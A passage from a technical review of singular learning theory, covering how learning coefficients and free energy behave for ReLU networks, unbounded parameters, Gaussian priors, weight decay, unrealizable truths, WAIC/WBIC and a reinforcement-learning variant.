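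*Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) finds another result that depends on the order of the limits. It takes a fraction f of a training step and measures the error in a second-order approximation of the change in loss, relative to the second-order term. With ReLU, this relative error can approach a nonzero value as f shrinks to zero, because units that switch on or off along the step add curvature that the ordinary second derivatives miss. With softplus, the error approaches zero at any fixed sharpness, even if the smoothed region is much narrower than the training step.

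Direct tests on ReLU networks are rare. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proves a theorem about local learning coefficients for analytic losses and tests it on three ReLU networks, two with one hidden layer and one with five. For each network, it compares the second derivatives of the loss with sampled estimates of the local coefficient at five parameters where the output is zero. The results "do not clearly support the claim", and the paper attributes this to ReLU not being analytic. Sampling error or the choice of parameters could also be responsible, since a ReLU network can output zero because its units are dead. Repeating the test at the same parameters with a smooth activation, at several values of τ, would help separate these explanations.

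## What changes when the parameters are unbounded?

A smooth activation provides the analyticity that Watanabe's theorems need, but the theorems also require a compact parameter set. A normal prior doesn't meet this requirement because it gives positive probability to weights of any size. Murfet and colleagues assume a compact parameter set in their theory but use a normal prior in their experiments. Weight decay, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the training loss, doesn't bound the weights either.

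Besides keeping the number of coordinate patches finite, compactness guarantees that an optimal parameter w0 exists, because a continuous L attains its minimum on a compact set, as Troiani and Murfet note. It also helps ensure that the largest absolute value of the log likelihood ratio f(x,w) over all w has finite moments, as the theory requires. In regression with unbounded weights, the network's output can be arbitrarily far from the true one, so this largest value is infinite for almost every x. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) also relies on compactness for a finite bound at this step when it checks Watanabe's conditions for a regression model with a polynomial mean.

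### The rescaling orbits

In a ReLU network, the optimal set itself is unbounded. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) calls the set of all rescaled versions of a network a scale orbit. Each hidden unit has one positive scale, so the orbit of a network with H hidden units usually has H dimensions.

Murfet and colleagues express the symmetry as a differential equation. For a hidden unit with incoming weights w_k, bias b and outgoing weights v_i, their Lemma 1 states that the network's output f satisfies

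(Σ w_k ∂/∂w_k + b ∂/∂b − Σ v_i ∂/∂v_i) f = 0

at every input that doesn't lie on a kink. To derive it, multiply w and b by c, divide v by c, and differentiate the unchanged output with respect to c at c = 1. For a single active unit v(wx + b), the three terms are vwx, vb and −v(wx + b), which add up to zero.

The equation gives a direction in which the output doesn't change. Following this direction both ways traces out the orbit, and a compact W cuts the orbit off at both ends.

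*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that rescaling can make the curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large. But the local learning coefficient is the same at every point on a rescaling orbit, because rescaling by a fixed c multiplies all volumes by the same constant. This changes the constant in the volume law but not λ or m.

With a flat prior on the whole space, the near-optimal volume is infinite for every tolerance t. Dinh and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer, n1 incoming weights and n2 outgoing ones. They take a small box of near-optimal parameters, multiply the incoming weights by c and divide the outgoing ones by c, which multiplies the box's volume by c^(n1−n2). If n1 and n2 differ, the volume grows without limit as c goes to infinity (n1 > n2) or to zero (n1 < n2). If they are equal, rescaling produces infinitely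 many non-overlapping boxes with the same volume.

The divergence is slow for the unit a·max(wx, 0) with aw = 1 at the optimum. The region where aw is within s of 1 and w lies between 1/R and R has area 4s·log R. Since s is proportional to √t, the exponent is 1/2 for every R, and the cutoff R affects only the constant.

### How a Gaussian prior weights an orbit

A normal prior with standard deviation σ makes the total finite. Write u for a unit's incoming weights and bias, and v for its outgoing weights. Along the orbit, the prior density is proportional to

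exp(−(c²|u|² + |v|²/c²)/(2σ²)),

which falls off quickly at both ends. It is highest where the unit is balanced, meaning that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal length.

The posterior also depends on how much volume there is at each scale. If the unit has n1 incoming parameters and n2 outgoing ones, the volume factor c^(n1−n2) shifts the peak, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the point where

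|u|² − |v|² = (n1 − n2)σ².

The shift is large in the 2020 experiment by Murfet and colleagues, where n1 = 3, n2 = 1 and σ = 50. Each true unit has incoming length 1.05 and outgoing weight 1, but the peak for that orbit has an incoming length of about 71 and an outgoing weight of about 0.015. A sampler that started at the true parameters would have to move far along the orbit to represent the posterior.

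Pal and Rai study a practical consequence for choosing the prior. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a bell curve around one trained parameter, and a common method then chooses the prior's precision 1/σ² to maximize the approximate marginal likelihood. For the unit c·max(ax, 0) with plenty of data, their formula gives a precision close to 1/(a² + c²), which is 0.5 when a = c = 1. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing c by 10 lowers it to about 0.01, although the network computes the same function. The exact marginal likelihood doesn't have this problem because it integrates over the whole orbit. Pal and Rai propose moving every network to a standard point on its orbit, such as the balanced one, before applying the approximation.

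### A case where unbounded weights are harmless

Take the unit a·max(wx, 0) again, with symmetric inputs and a true output of zero. Up to a constant factor, K = (aw)², as in the cross example, but the two axes that make up W0 now extend to infinity. Let a and w have independent standard normal priors. For small z, the density of the product z = aw is close to (log(2/|z|) − 0.577)/π. Integrating it from −√t to √t gives

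V(t) ≈ (√t/π)(log(1/t) + 2.23).

So λ = 1/2 and m = 2, just as for a uniform prior on a square.

The tails don't change the leading term. For a given w with |w| > R, a must lie within √t/R of zero, which has probability at most 0.8√t/R, so the parameters with |w| > R contribute at most a multiple of √t, without the logarithm. In terms of z, the loss is z², and the logarithm comes from the prior density of z, which is infinite at zero.

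### An optimum at infinity

Unbounded weights do matter when the loss has no minimum. Let x be uniform on [−1, 1] and let the label be 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x. A logistic regression with one weight gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). For w > 0, its expected loss is

L(w) = ∫ log(1 + e^(−wx)) dx, with x running from 0 to 1,

which equals 1/w times the integral of log(1 + e^(−u)) from 0 to w. As w grows, that integral tends to π²/12, so L(w) ≈ 0.82/w. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, and W0 is empty. We can still define K as the loss minus its infimum, which gives K ≈ 0.82/w.

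With a standard normal prior, the free energy is approximately the smallest value of

0.82n/w + w²/2.

The minimum is at w = (0.82n)^(1/3). The first term is then (0.82n)^(2/3) and the second is half as large, so

F_n ≈ 1.5 (0.82n)^(2/3) ≈ 1.3 n^(2/3).

The randomness of the data doesn't change the leading term, because at this w the total loss on the n examples has a mean of order n^(2/3) and a standard deviation of only order n^(1/3).

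With a million samples, F_n is about 13,000, whereas ½ log n is 6.9. The posterior is concentrated near w = 94, and the generalization error is about 0.88 n^(−1/3), or 0.009, rather than of order 1/n. No finite λ describes this, because K < t requires w > 0.82/t, and under a normal prior the probability of such weights falls faster than any power of t as t shrinks.

A prior with heavier tails restores the power law. Suppose that the prior probability of w > r is close to C·r^(−α) for large r. Then

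V(t) ≈ C(t/0.82)^α,

so λ = α and m = 1. The free energy agrees: when w is of order n, only the few inputs within about 1/n of zero contribute to the total loss, which therefore stays bounded in probability, and F_n = α log n + O_p(1). The learning coefficient now measures the tail of the prior, and it can be any positive number even though the model has just one parameter.

The tails also become heavier if w is a product of several weights with separate normal priors, as in a chain of linear layers. With L standard normal factors, the product reaches w when each factor has size only w^(1/L), and the leading term becomes (1 + L/2)(0.82n)^(2/(L+2)).

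| Prior on w | Leading term of F_n | Value for a million samples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 1.3 n^(2/3) | 13,000 |
| Product of two standard normals | 1.8 n^(1/2) | 1,800 |
| Product of ten standard normals | 5.8 n^(1/6) | 58 |
| Cauchy (α = 1) | log n | 13.8 |

Adding the point at infinity makes the parameter set compact, but Watanabe's theory still doesn't cover a normal prior. With u = 1/w, K is close to 0.82u near u = 0. A prior with tail exponent α has a density proportional to u^(α−1) there, and the rule (h + 1)/(2k) for monomials, with h = α − 1 and 2k = 1, again gives λ = α. The normal density becomes e^(−1/(2u²))/u², up to a constant. This vanishes faster than any power of u, so it can't be written as a nonzero analytic function times a positive smooth one, which is the form Watanabe requires.

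A ReLU classifier has the same problem if the labels are a deterministic function of the input and the network can separate the classes. Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant then always lowers the loss.

### When does a best ReLU network exist?

For squared error, ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output avoid this problem under mild conditions. Dereich and Kassing (2024) prove in *On the Existence of Optimal Shallow Feedforward Networks with ReLU Activation* (*Journal of Machine Learning*) that for every width, some network attains the smallest expected error possible at that width, even if the target function is not itself a ReLU network. They assume that the target is continuous and that the inputs have a continuous density that is positive exactly on a bounded convex set.

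Their more general theorem allows other losses, as long as the loss varies continuously with the input, is strictly convex in the network's output and attains its minimum. If a label is certain to be 1, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the output. This loss is strictly convex but has no minimum, so the theorem doesn't cover the logistic example. If the probability that the label is 1 varies continuously with the input and stays strictly between 0 and 1, the expected logistic loss has a minimum and the theorem applies.

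A best network could fail to exist because ReLU networks can approach functions that they can't represent. The two-unit network

κ·max(x, 0) − κ·max(x − 1/κ, 0)

rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 1/κ. As κ goes to infinity it becomes a step, which no ReLU network can compute. Dereich and Kassing therefore add such limits to the search space. Their "generalized responses" are sums of an affine function and further affine functions that are each switched on in one half-space, with jumps allowed at the boundaries. A term that jumps counts as two units. In this larger space, a best function exists even under weaker conditions, essentially that the loss goes to infinity when the output does.

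The second step of the proof rules out jumps by replacing a jump with a steep ramp. On the ramp, the output passes through the values between the two sides of the jump, and strict convexity makes the average loss over these values smaller than the average of the losses at the two ends. The proof compares two ways of building the ramp and shows that at least one gives a lower loss than the jump. Without the conditions for this step, the best function may be a discontinuous one that networks approach only as their weights diverge.

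With smooth activations, there is often no best network. Dereich and Kassing cite results showing this for tanh, softplus and several others, even when the target is a polynomial. For example, suppose the model is a·tanh(wx), the truth is x and the inputs are uniform on [−1, 1]. Small w and large a can bring the network arbitrarily close to the truth, but no finite parameters match it. With the best w for a given large a, K ≈ 1/(790a⁴). Under a standard normal prior, minimizing n/(790a⁴) + a²/2 gives a complexity penalty with leading term 0.13 n^(1/3). Although the model is analytic, this penalty doesn't follow the λ log n law. Two ReLU units, by contrast, represent x exactly as max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0).

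The existence theorem doesn't extend to every ReLU network. Dereich and Kassing note that counterexamples exist for networks with several outputs trained on finitely many examples. Even when a best network exists, W0 is unbounded because it contains that network's rescaling orbit.

### Fixed priors and weight decay

People often describe weight decay as a Gaussian prior, but whether the prior stays fixed depends on how the decay coefficient changes with n. The most probable parameter under a fixed normal prior minimizes

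nL_n(w) + |w|²/(2σ²).

After dividing by n, the penalty on the average loss has coefficient 1/(2nσ²), which goes to zero. The prior leaves W0 unchanged and only determines how the posterior spreads over it. If W0 is empty, as in the logistic example, the most probable weight grows like n^(1/3).

If we instead minimize L_n(w) + (γ/2)|w|² with a constant γ, the corresponding prior has variance 1/(nγ) and narrows as n grows. In the limit, the optimal parameters minimize L(w) + (γ/2)|w|² and generally differ from the minima of L. This penalized loss has a minimum whenever L is continuous, because the penalty goes to infinity with the weights. In the logistic example with γ = 0.0001, the optimal weight is about 20 and K stays at about 0.04 regardless of sample size.

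A constant γ also removes the rescaling orbits. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, prove that each orbit has a single point with the smallest sum of squared weights, leaving out the biases. For the unit a·max(wx, 0) with inputs uniform on [−1, 1] and truth max(x, 0), the penalized loss for positive a and w is

(aw − 1)²/12 + (γ/2)(a² + w²).

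If γ < 1/6, the minimum is at a = w = √(1 − 6γ). This single point replaces the curve of minima aw = 1, and its product aw is slightly below 1. Multiplying w by e^s and dividing a by e^s adds about 2γs² to the loss, so the loss is quadratic in both directions near the minimum, and the exponent for the penalized loss is 1 instead of 1/2. With γ = 0.0001, the data and penalty together begin to single out the balanced point at about n = 1/(2γ) = 5,000 samples.

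A learning coefficient calculated for a fixed prior doesn't describe a model with this narrowing prior, because the free energy is different. The prior density at the optimum grows in proportion to n, which cancels the log n term from the bowl around it. The leading penalty is n(γ − 3γ²), where γ − 3γ² is the smallest penalized loss. For a million samples, the penalty is about 100.

In practice, weight decay may not collapse the orbits completely. Laurent and colleagues used weight decay to train many copies of OptuNet, an image classifier with 392 parameters. None of them reached the smallest sum of squared weights on its orbit, so rescaling alone would have lowered each network's penalty. This can't happen at an exact minimum of the penalized loss. Training may have stopped too early, or the decay may also have acted on the biases, which the comparison leaves out.

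### Applying the compact theorem to a Gaussian prior

A large compact set can contain nearly all of a prior's mass while the posterior lies outside it, so Watanabe's argument for the normal prior in his tanh experiment, which relies on such a set, isn't sufficient in general. In the logistic example, the interval from −10 to 10 contains all but about 10^(−23) of the mass of a standard normal prior, but with a million samples the posterior lies near 94.

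Cutting the prior off at a fixed R doesn't solve the problem either. The best allowed weight in the logistic example is then R, and because the loss has a nonzero slope there, λ = 1 for every R. The minimum loss of about 0.82/R adds about 0.82n/R to the free energy. The compact theorem can be correct for each R without revealing the n^(2/3) law.

If some finite parameter reproduces the truth, we can let R grow with n. Each likelihood ratio has mean 1, so the expected contribution of the parameters with |w| > R to the integral Z_n(1) is exactly their prior probability. For a normal prior with standard deviation σ and R = σ√(C log n), that probability is n^(−C/2), apart from powers of log n. If C > 2λ, Markov's inequality shows that their contribution is negligible compared with n^(−λ), so we only need to control the integral over a ball whose radius grows like √(log n).

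For the full free energy formula to hold under a normal prior, the following conditions are sufficient:

- The truth is realizable at a finite parameter.
- The pair (λ, m) for the ball of radius R stops changing once R is large.
- Watanabe's other conditions hold on each ball, and the remainder in his formula stays bounded in probability as R grows like √(log n).

The last condition is the hard one because the compact theorem puts no limit on how the remainder depends on R. If the remainder grows like log log n, the λ log n term still holds, but the multiplicity term may not.

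ReLU regression with a realizable truth and bounded inputs nearly meets these conditions, apart from analyticity. In a ball of radius √(C log n), the network's outputs and their rates of change are at most powers of log n, so the earlier bounds on the free energy weaken only by terms of order log log n. If the inputs are also uniform on a polytope, K is semialgebraic on the whole parameter space. Volumes should then depend on R only through powers of R and logarithms, which again contribute terms of order log log n. This suggests that the penalty is still λ log n to leading order under a normal prior, but the argument is a sketch, not a published theorem.

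One can also remove the orbits before applying the theorem. Dereich and Kassing describe each unit by the direction of its incoming weights, the position of its kink and the change of slope there, none of which depend on the unit's scale. The directions form a compact set, but the positions and slopes can still be arbitrarily large. The prior also changes form in these coordinates. In the harmless example, its density becomes infinite where the change of slope is zero. This violates Watanabe's condition on the prior, and the calculation of m has to account for it.

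## What happens when no parameter gives the true distribution?

The free energy bounds for ReLU regression assumed that some parameter gives the true distribution. This is rarely plausible with real data. For example, the relation between a photograph and its label is unlikely to be a ReLU network with exactly the chosen number of units. A best parameter w0 may still exist, but K no longer limits how much the log likelihood ratio f varies. Murfet and colleagues call realizability critical to the standard results, and point to relatively finite variance as the condition for dropping that assumption.

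### Relatively finite variance

As stated earlier, the condition is that, for some constants c, ε > 0,

E[f(X,w)] ≥ c E[f(X,w)²] whenever K(w) ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is K(w), so the random function nK_n(w) has mean nK(w) and standard deviation at most √(nK(w)/c). Once nK(w) is much larger than 1/c, the standard deviation is small compared with the mean, and w is unlikely to fit the data better than w0.

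Under this condition, all optimal parameters give the same distribution. If w1 is also optimal, then K(w1) = 0, so 0 ≥ c E[f(X,w1)²]. Therefore f(X,w1) = 0 with probability one, which means p(x|w1) = p(x|w0) for almost every x under the true distribution.

For realizable regression with Gaussian noise and bounded outputs, the condition always holds. Let Δ be the network's output minus the true output, with |Δ| ≤ B, and let e be the noise, with variance 1. Then f = ½Δ² − eΔ, and

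E[f] = ½E[Δ²], while E[f²] = E[Δ²] + ¼E[Δ⁴] ≤ (1 + B²/4) E[Δ²].

So c = 2/(4 + B²) works for every w. The proof uses no derivatives, so it covers ReLU networks. It also covers the narrow bump with fixed slope. The free energy formula failed for that bump, so relatively finite variance can't replace analyticity.

If the truth isn't realizable, let g\* be the best function in the model, h the true function and Δ the network's output minus g\*. Then

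K = ½E[Δ²] − E[(h − g\*)Δ].

For bounded functions, E[f²] is still at most a constant times E[Δ²], so whether the condition holds depends on the second term of K. A model is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its functions. In a convex model, a small step from g\* towards another function in the model can't lower the loss, so E[(h − g\*)Δ] ≤ 0. Then K ≥ ½E[Δ²], and the condition holds. Linear regression is convex, but networks with a fixed number of hidden units generally aren't.

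### A parabola in the plane

The smallest example of such a model has one parameter w. It is a normal distribution in the plane with identity covariance and mean (w, w²). The truth has the same covariance and mean (0, r), with r ≥ 0, so it is realizable only for r = 0. As w varies, the model's mean moves along a parabola. The loss is half the squared distance from that mean to (0, r), plus a constant:

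L(w) = ½[(1 − 2r)w² + w⁴] + constant.

The log likelihood ratio is a polynomial in w, so analyticity is never the problem here. Let the prior density be smooth and positive on a bounded interval around the optimal parameters. Write ξ1 and ξ2 for the sums of the noise in the two coordinates, divided by √n. They are independent standard normal variables for every n. If r ≤ 1/2, the only optimal parameter is w = 0, and

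nK_n(w) = nK(w) − √n·wξ1 − √n·w²ξ2.

For these values of r, f has variance w² + w⁴.

Suppose first that r < 1/2. Near w = 0, K is close to ½(1 − 2r)w² and E[f²] is close to w². Relatively finite variance therefore holds, but the largest possible c is close to (1 − 2r)/2, which shrinks to zero as r approaches 1/2. At w = s/√n, nK_n is approximately ½(1 − 2r)s² − sξ1. Integrating e^(−nK_n) over s gives

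F_n = nL_n(0) + ½ log n − ξ1²/(2(1 − 2r)) + constant + o_p(1).

This is Watanabe's formula with λ = 1/2 and m = 1, but the mean of the random term is −0.5 at r = 0 and −50 at r = 0.495. The approximation also holds only when n is well above (1 − 2r)^(−3), which is a million at r = 0.495.

At r = 1/2, the truth lies at the centre of the circle that fits the parabola most closely at its lowest point. Moving along the parabola from w = 0 barely changes the distance to the truth, so K = ½w⁴. The variance of f is still about w², so K/E[f²] tends to zero and the condition fails. The volume law still holds, since V(t) is proportional to t^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. But the noise now determines where the posterior lies. With w = n^(−1/6)s,

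nK_n = n^(1/3)(½s⁴ − sξ1) − n^(1/6)s²ξ2.

The expression in brackets is smallest at s = (ξ1/2)^(1/3), where it equals −(3/2)(|ξ1|/2)^(4/3). The posterior concentrates around this point, and

F_n = nL_n(0) − (3/2)(|ξ1|/2)^(4/3) n^(1/3) + O_p(n^(1/6)).

The n^(1/3) term has a mean of about −0.49 n^(1/3). With a million samples this is −49, whereas ¼ log n is 3.5. The coefficient of log n also changes, from λ = ¼ to ⅓, because the posterior has a width of order n^(−1/3). If K vanished like w^(2k) while the variance of f stayed of order w², the same calculation would give a random term of order n^((k−1)/(2k−1)), whose exponent approaches 1/2 as k grows.

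For r > 1/2, two points of the parabola are equally close to the truth. They have w = a and w = −a, where a = √(r − 1/2), and K = ½(w² − a²)². The corresponding distributions have different means, (a, a²) and (−a, a²), so relatively finite variance is impossible. On the data, their losses differ by

nL_n(−a) − nL_n(a) = 2a√n·ξ1,

so nearly all of the posterior usually lies near the optimum that fits the sample better. K is quadratic around each optimum, which contributes ½ log n:

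F_n = n·min(L_n(a), L_n(−a)) + ½ log n + O_p(1).

The formula has its usual form, except that the data determine which optimum appears in it. The smaller of the two losses lies a|ξ1|/√n below their average, and therefore

E[F_n] = nL(w0) − a√(2/π)·√n + ½ log n + O(1).

| | r < 1/2 | r = 1/2 | r > 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal distributions | One | One | Two |
| K near an optimum | Quadratic | Quartic | Quadratic |
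| Order of the extra random term in F_n | Bounded | n^(1/3) | √n |
| Its mean for a million samples | −0.5 at r = 0 | −49 | −564 at r = 1 |
| Leading term of E[G_n] | 1/(2n) | −0.16 n^(−2/3) | −0.40 a/√n |

The generalization error G_n can be negative because it compares the predictive distribution with the best single parameter. The predictive distribution averages over parameters and needn't belong to the model, so it can be closer to an unrealizable truth than any parameter is. For r > 1/2, this happens when ξ1 is so close to zero that both optima keep a substantial share of the posterior. This has probability of order 1/√n, and the improvement is then of order 1. On most other data sets, one optimum dominates and the error is of order 1/n.

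### Several optimal distributions

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, prove a general result for finitely many optimal distributions. They assume that W is compact and that W0 splits into disjoint parts. All parameters in one part must give the same distribution, and relatively finite variance must hold around each part separately. They also apply Watanabe's earlier theorems to each part, so they still need analyticity. Their result is

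E[F_n] = nL(w0) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1).

To define μ, choose one optimal parameter w_i from each part. The numbers √n(L(w0) − L_n(w_i)) converge jointly to a normal vector with mean zero, and μ is the expected value of its largest entry. For two optimal distributions p1 and p2,

μ = √(Var[log p1(X) − log p2(X)]/(2π)),

which equals a√(2/π) for the parabola.

The coefficients λ̂ and m̂ are averages over the parts, weighted by the probability that each part fits the data best. In the realizable case, the part with the smallest λ dominates as n grows. In the unrealizable case, differences in fit are of order √n and outweigh differences in complexity, which are of order log n, so a part with a large λ can still dominate.

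If E[G_n] has an asymptotic expansion, which the paper assumes, its leading term is −μ/(2√n). Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute this improvement to the posterior moving to the optimal distribution nearest the sample. In the parabola example, this shift explains the lower training loss but not the lower loss on new data, because both optimal distributions have the same expected loss. The improvement on new data comes from the rare samples for which the posterior mixes the two optimal distributions, and integrating over those samples gives exactly −μ/(2√n).

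Their experiment uses a single sigmoid unit, σ(ax + b), with inputs uniform on [−2, 2]. The true function rises from 0 to 1, stays at 1 between −1 and 1, and falls back to 0. The unit can fit the rise or the fall but not both, so there are two optimal parameters, (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71). The noise has standard deviation 0.2. They computed the average free energy for sample sizes from 100 to 600, using 10,000 to 60,000 data sets per size, and found that it differed from the theoretical prediction by a roughly constant amount, as expected.

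This is a meaningful test because the new term is large. Numerical integration gives a μ of about 1.8, so μ√n is about 43 at n = 600, compared with 6.4 for log n. The printed prior allows only values of a between 0 and 20, which would exclude one of the two optima and remove the √n term. The results match the theory for two optima, so the printed range is probably a misprint.

Nagayasu and Watanabe predict that √n is the largest order such a term can have. A short argument supports this when the log likelihood obeys a central limit theorem uniformly over W. Then L_n(w) is at least L(w0) − O_p(1/√n) for all w at once, and F_n can't be smaller than n times the minimum of L_n. ReLU regression with bounded weights and inputs meets this condition if the labels have a finite fourth moment, because the log likelihood contains the squared label.

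### The renormalizable condition and the singular fluctuation

Watanabe had already studied unrealizable truths with a single optimal distribution p0 in his 2010 paper on learning curves. His renormalizable condition requires constants A, ε > 0 such that

L(w) − L(w0) ≥ A·D(p0‖p_w) whenever D(p0‖p_w) ≤ ε,

where D(p0‖p_w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p0 to the model's distribution at w. For distributions close to p0, this divergence is comparable to the mean of f² for data drawn from p0. Relatively finite variance uses data drawn from the truth q instead. In Gaussian regression with bounded outputs the two conditions are equivalent, because both second moments lie between constant multiples of E[Δ²]. In the parabola example, D(p0‖p_w) = ½(w² + w⁴), so A can be at most about 1 − 2r near the optimum, and this condition also fails at r = 1/2.

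Under the renormalizable condition and analyticity, λ and the singular fluctuation ν determine the expected losses. ν is defined through the sum, over data points, of the posterior variance of log p(X_i|w). Watanabe calls this sum the functional variance, V_n, and at β = 1 its mean tends to 2ν. The next table gives each expected loss minus L(w0), multiplied by n, also at β = 1.

| | On new data | On the training data |
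|---|---|---|
| Predictive distribution | λ | λ − 2ν |
| Average over single posterior draws | λ + ν | λ − ν |

For a regular truth, λ = d/2 and ν = ½ tr(IJ⁻¹), where I is the covariance matrix of the gradient of log p(X|w) at w0, and J is the matrix of second derivatives of L at w0. If the truth is also realizable, I = J and ν = λ. For the parabola with r < 1/2, I = 1 and J = 1 − 2r, so ν = 1/(2(1 − 2r)). As r approaches 1/2, ν grows without limit, while λ stays at 1/2.

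### WAIC and WBIC

Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates the generalization loss, and his widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) estimates the free energy, as *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) summarizes.

At β = 1, WAIC is the training loss of the predictive distribution plus V_n/n. According to the table, the training loss is too low by 2ν/n on average. Adding V_n/n corrects this, and we can compute it without knowing λ, ν or the true distribution. Watanabe also proved that WAIC is asymptotically equivalent to Bayesian cross-validation, which tests how well a posterior computed from the other data points predicts each point.

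WAIC can work even where the λ/n law fails. Watanabe derives it by expanding a generating function for the losses, and needs only the third-order terms and the changes from n − 1 to n samples to be small enough. He checks this on a model with mean (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)) and a truth centred at the origin, which behaves like the parabola at r = 1/2. There V_n grows like n^(1/3), but the mean of WAIC still agrees with the expected generalization loss up to an error smaller than n^(−2/3). (The constant Q in his formulas is about 0.83 but should be about 0.33, because a factor of 2^(−4/3) is missing. The exponents and the conclusion about WAIC are unaffected.)

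WBIC is the posterior average of nL_n(w) at β = 1/log n. Watanabe presents it as usable even for unrealizable and singular truths, but his proof assumes relatively finite variance. Short summaries can omit this assumption. For example, the introduction to *Learning under Singularity* (2024) describes WBIC as valid even for singular or unrealizable models. By contrast, *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) states that the truth, model and prior must together satisfy Watanabe's conditions.

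For the parabola at r = 1/2, WBIC includes the n^(1/3) term but has ½ log n where F_n has ⅓ log n, so it overestimates F_n by (1/6) log n, or 2.3 for a million samples. Estimating λ from WBIC by subtracting nL_n(0) and dividing by log n gives about −3 on average for a million samples, although λ is 1/4.

Nagayasu and Watanabe leave open whether the criteria work when there are several optimal distributions. For the parabola with r > 1/2, a direct calculation suggests that they do in a limited sense. WBIC agrees with F_n up to a bounded error. Relative to L(w0), the expected training loss is −3μ/(2√n) and the mean of V_n/n is μ/√n, so WAIC has the correct mean of −μ/(2√n). But V_n is bounded on most data sets and of order n on a few, so WAIC can still be misleading for any one sample even though it is right on average. These calculations may be unpublished, and they cover only this example.

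### A reinforcement-learning version

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples, a different assumption can replace relatively finite variance. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) prove a free energy formula for this setting in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*.

A policy with parameter w gives the probability of each action. Together with the environment, it determines a distribution q_w over trajectories, the sequences of states, observations and actions in one episode. The regret of w is the highest expected return of any policy in the model minus the expected return of this one, and it plays the role of K. For a trajectory τ, let g(τ) be the optimal expected return from its starting state minus the return of τ itself. If a policy with parameter w_i produced the trajectory τ_i, then

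(q_w(τ_i)/q_{w_i}(τ_i)) · g(τ_i)

has the regret of w as its mean, provided that the model contains an optimal policy. Averaging this quantity over n trajectories therefore estimates the regret of a policy from episodes that other policies produced. The generalized posterior is proportional to the prior times e^(−n · estimated regret).

The main condition is that g(τ) ≥ 0 for every trajectory that can occur, which means that no episode earns more than the optimal expected return from its starting state. This holds whenever the environment is deterministic. If the probability ratios are also bounded, each term of the average lies between 0 and some M. Its second moment is then at most M times its mean, so the relatively finite variance condition holds with c = 1/M. In the parabola example, by contrast, f takes both signs, and its positive and negative values can nearly cancel when averaged.

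If this condition holds, the parameter set is compact and the policies are analytic, then the free energy of a small neighbourhood of an optimal policy is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1). It has no term of order n because the estimated regret of an optimal policy is exactly zero. The condition is recent, and Elliott and colleagues credit Edmund Lau with finding an error in its original form.

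Randomness in the environment can break the condition. Suppose two actions each win with probability 1/2, and w is the probability of choosing the first. Every policy is optimal, so the regret is zero for all w. But g is negative for a win, because a win earns more than the optimal expected return of 1/2. If the data come from a policy that chooses each action half the time, the posterior favours whichever action won more often in the data, and the free energy contains a random term with a mean of about −0.40√n. The same effect occurs for the parabola with two optima. Elliott and colleagues say that environments with randomness will need new techniques, which might build on the result for several optimal distributions.

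At a local minimum of the regret that isn't global, they assume a version of relatively finite variance directly, and it has to be checked case by case. It also has to be checked in supervised learning near a local minimum whose loss is above the global one, because no parameter nearby gives the true distribution, even if a parameter elsewhere does. The condition holds at the local minima discussed earlier, where every unit of a ReLU network is strictly dead, because only the output bias matters there and both K and E[f²] are quadratic in it.

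Elliott and colleagues also trained agents to find a goal in an 11 × 11 grid. As regret fell in stages, the mean estimate of the local learning coefficient rose from 28 to 126 and then to 329. The theorem doesn't cover these agents, although the environment is deterministic. Their networks use ReLU and max-pooling, and their softmax output can't give an action a probability of exactly zero, so the optimal policies lie at infinity, as in the logistic example.

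### Checking the condition on real data

Relatively finite variance depends on the true distribution and the best parameter, and we know neither for real data. It also concerns the limit as K goes to zero, which we can't resolve with a finite sample. If we estimate K(w) from n new data points, the standard error is about √(E[f²]/n). For the parabola at r = 1/2, K exceeds this error only when |w| is above (4/n)^(1/6). With a million samples, the ratio K/E[f²] at this threshold is about 0.008, so we can't distinguish a constant c much smaller than that ratio from zero using the data.

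A near-tie between two parameters can affect the free energy like an exact tie, even at large n. If r > 1/2, shifting the truth slightly from (0, r) to (δ, r) leaves only one optimal parameter, and the condition then holds if ε is small enough. But the losses at the two original optima differ by only about 2aδ, while the noise in their difference is 2a/√n, so the free energy behaves as if there were two optima until n is well above 1/δ², which is a million for δ = 0.001. Symmetry can also make a tie exact, as in the sigmoid experiment.

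We can partly check the λ/n law by computing the functional variance V_n from posterior samples. If V_n keeps growing with n, the law is in doubt. But a stable V_n is only weak evidence for the law, since V_n is bounded on most data sets even when the parabola has two optima.

### When a larger model always fits better

For a fixed model, an unrealizable truth adds n(L(w0) − S) to the free energy, where L(w0) is the model's best achievable loss and S is the entropy of the truth. If L(w0) keeps falling as the model grows, this term favours larger models at larger sample sizes, and no single λ describes the result.

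Take ReLU networks with one input and suppose that the true function is x² on [0, 1], with uniform inputs and noise of variance 1. The best piecewise linear function with H pieces uses pieces of equal length, and its loss exceeds S by 1/(360H⁴). Such a function has 2H free numbers: H − 1 joints, H slopes and one height. If K is quadratic in all of them, λ = H. The excess of the free energy over nS is then approximately

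n/(360H⁴) + H log n.

The total is smallest near H = (n/(90 log n))^(1/5). The best choice is H = 4 for a million samples, with a total of 66, and H = 14 for a billion, with a total of 362. The minimum grows like n^(1/5)(log n)^(4/5) instead of log n. This estimate ignores the bounded remainder in each free energy formula, and Watanabe's theorem doesn't limit how that remainder grows with H.

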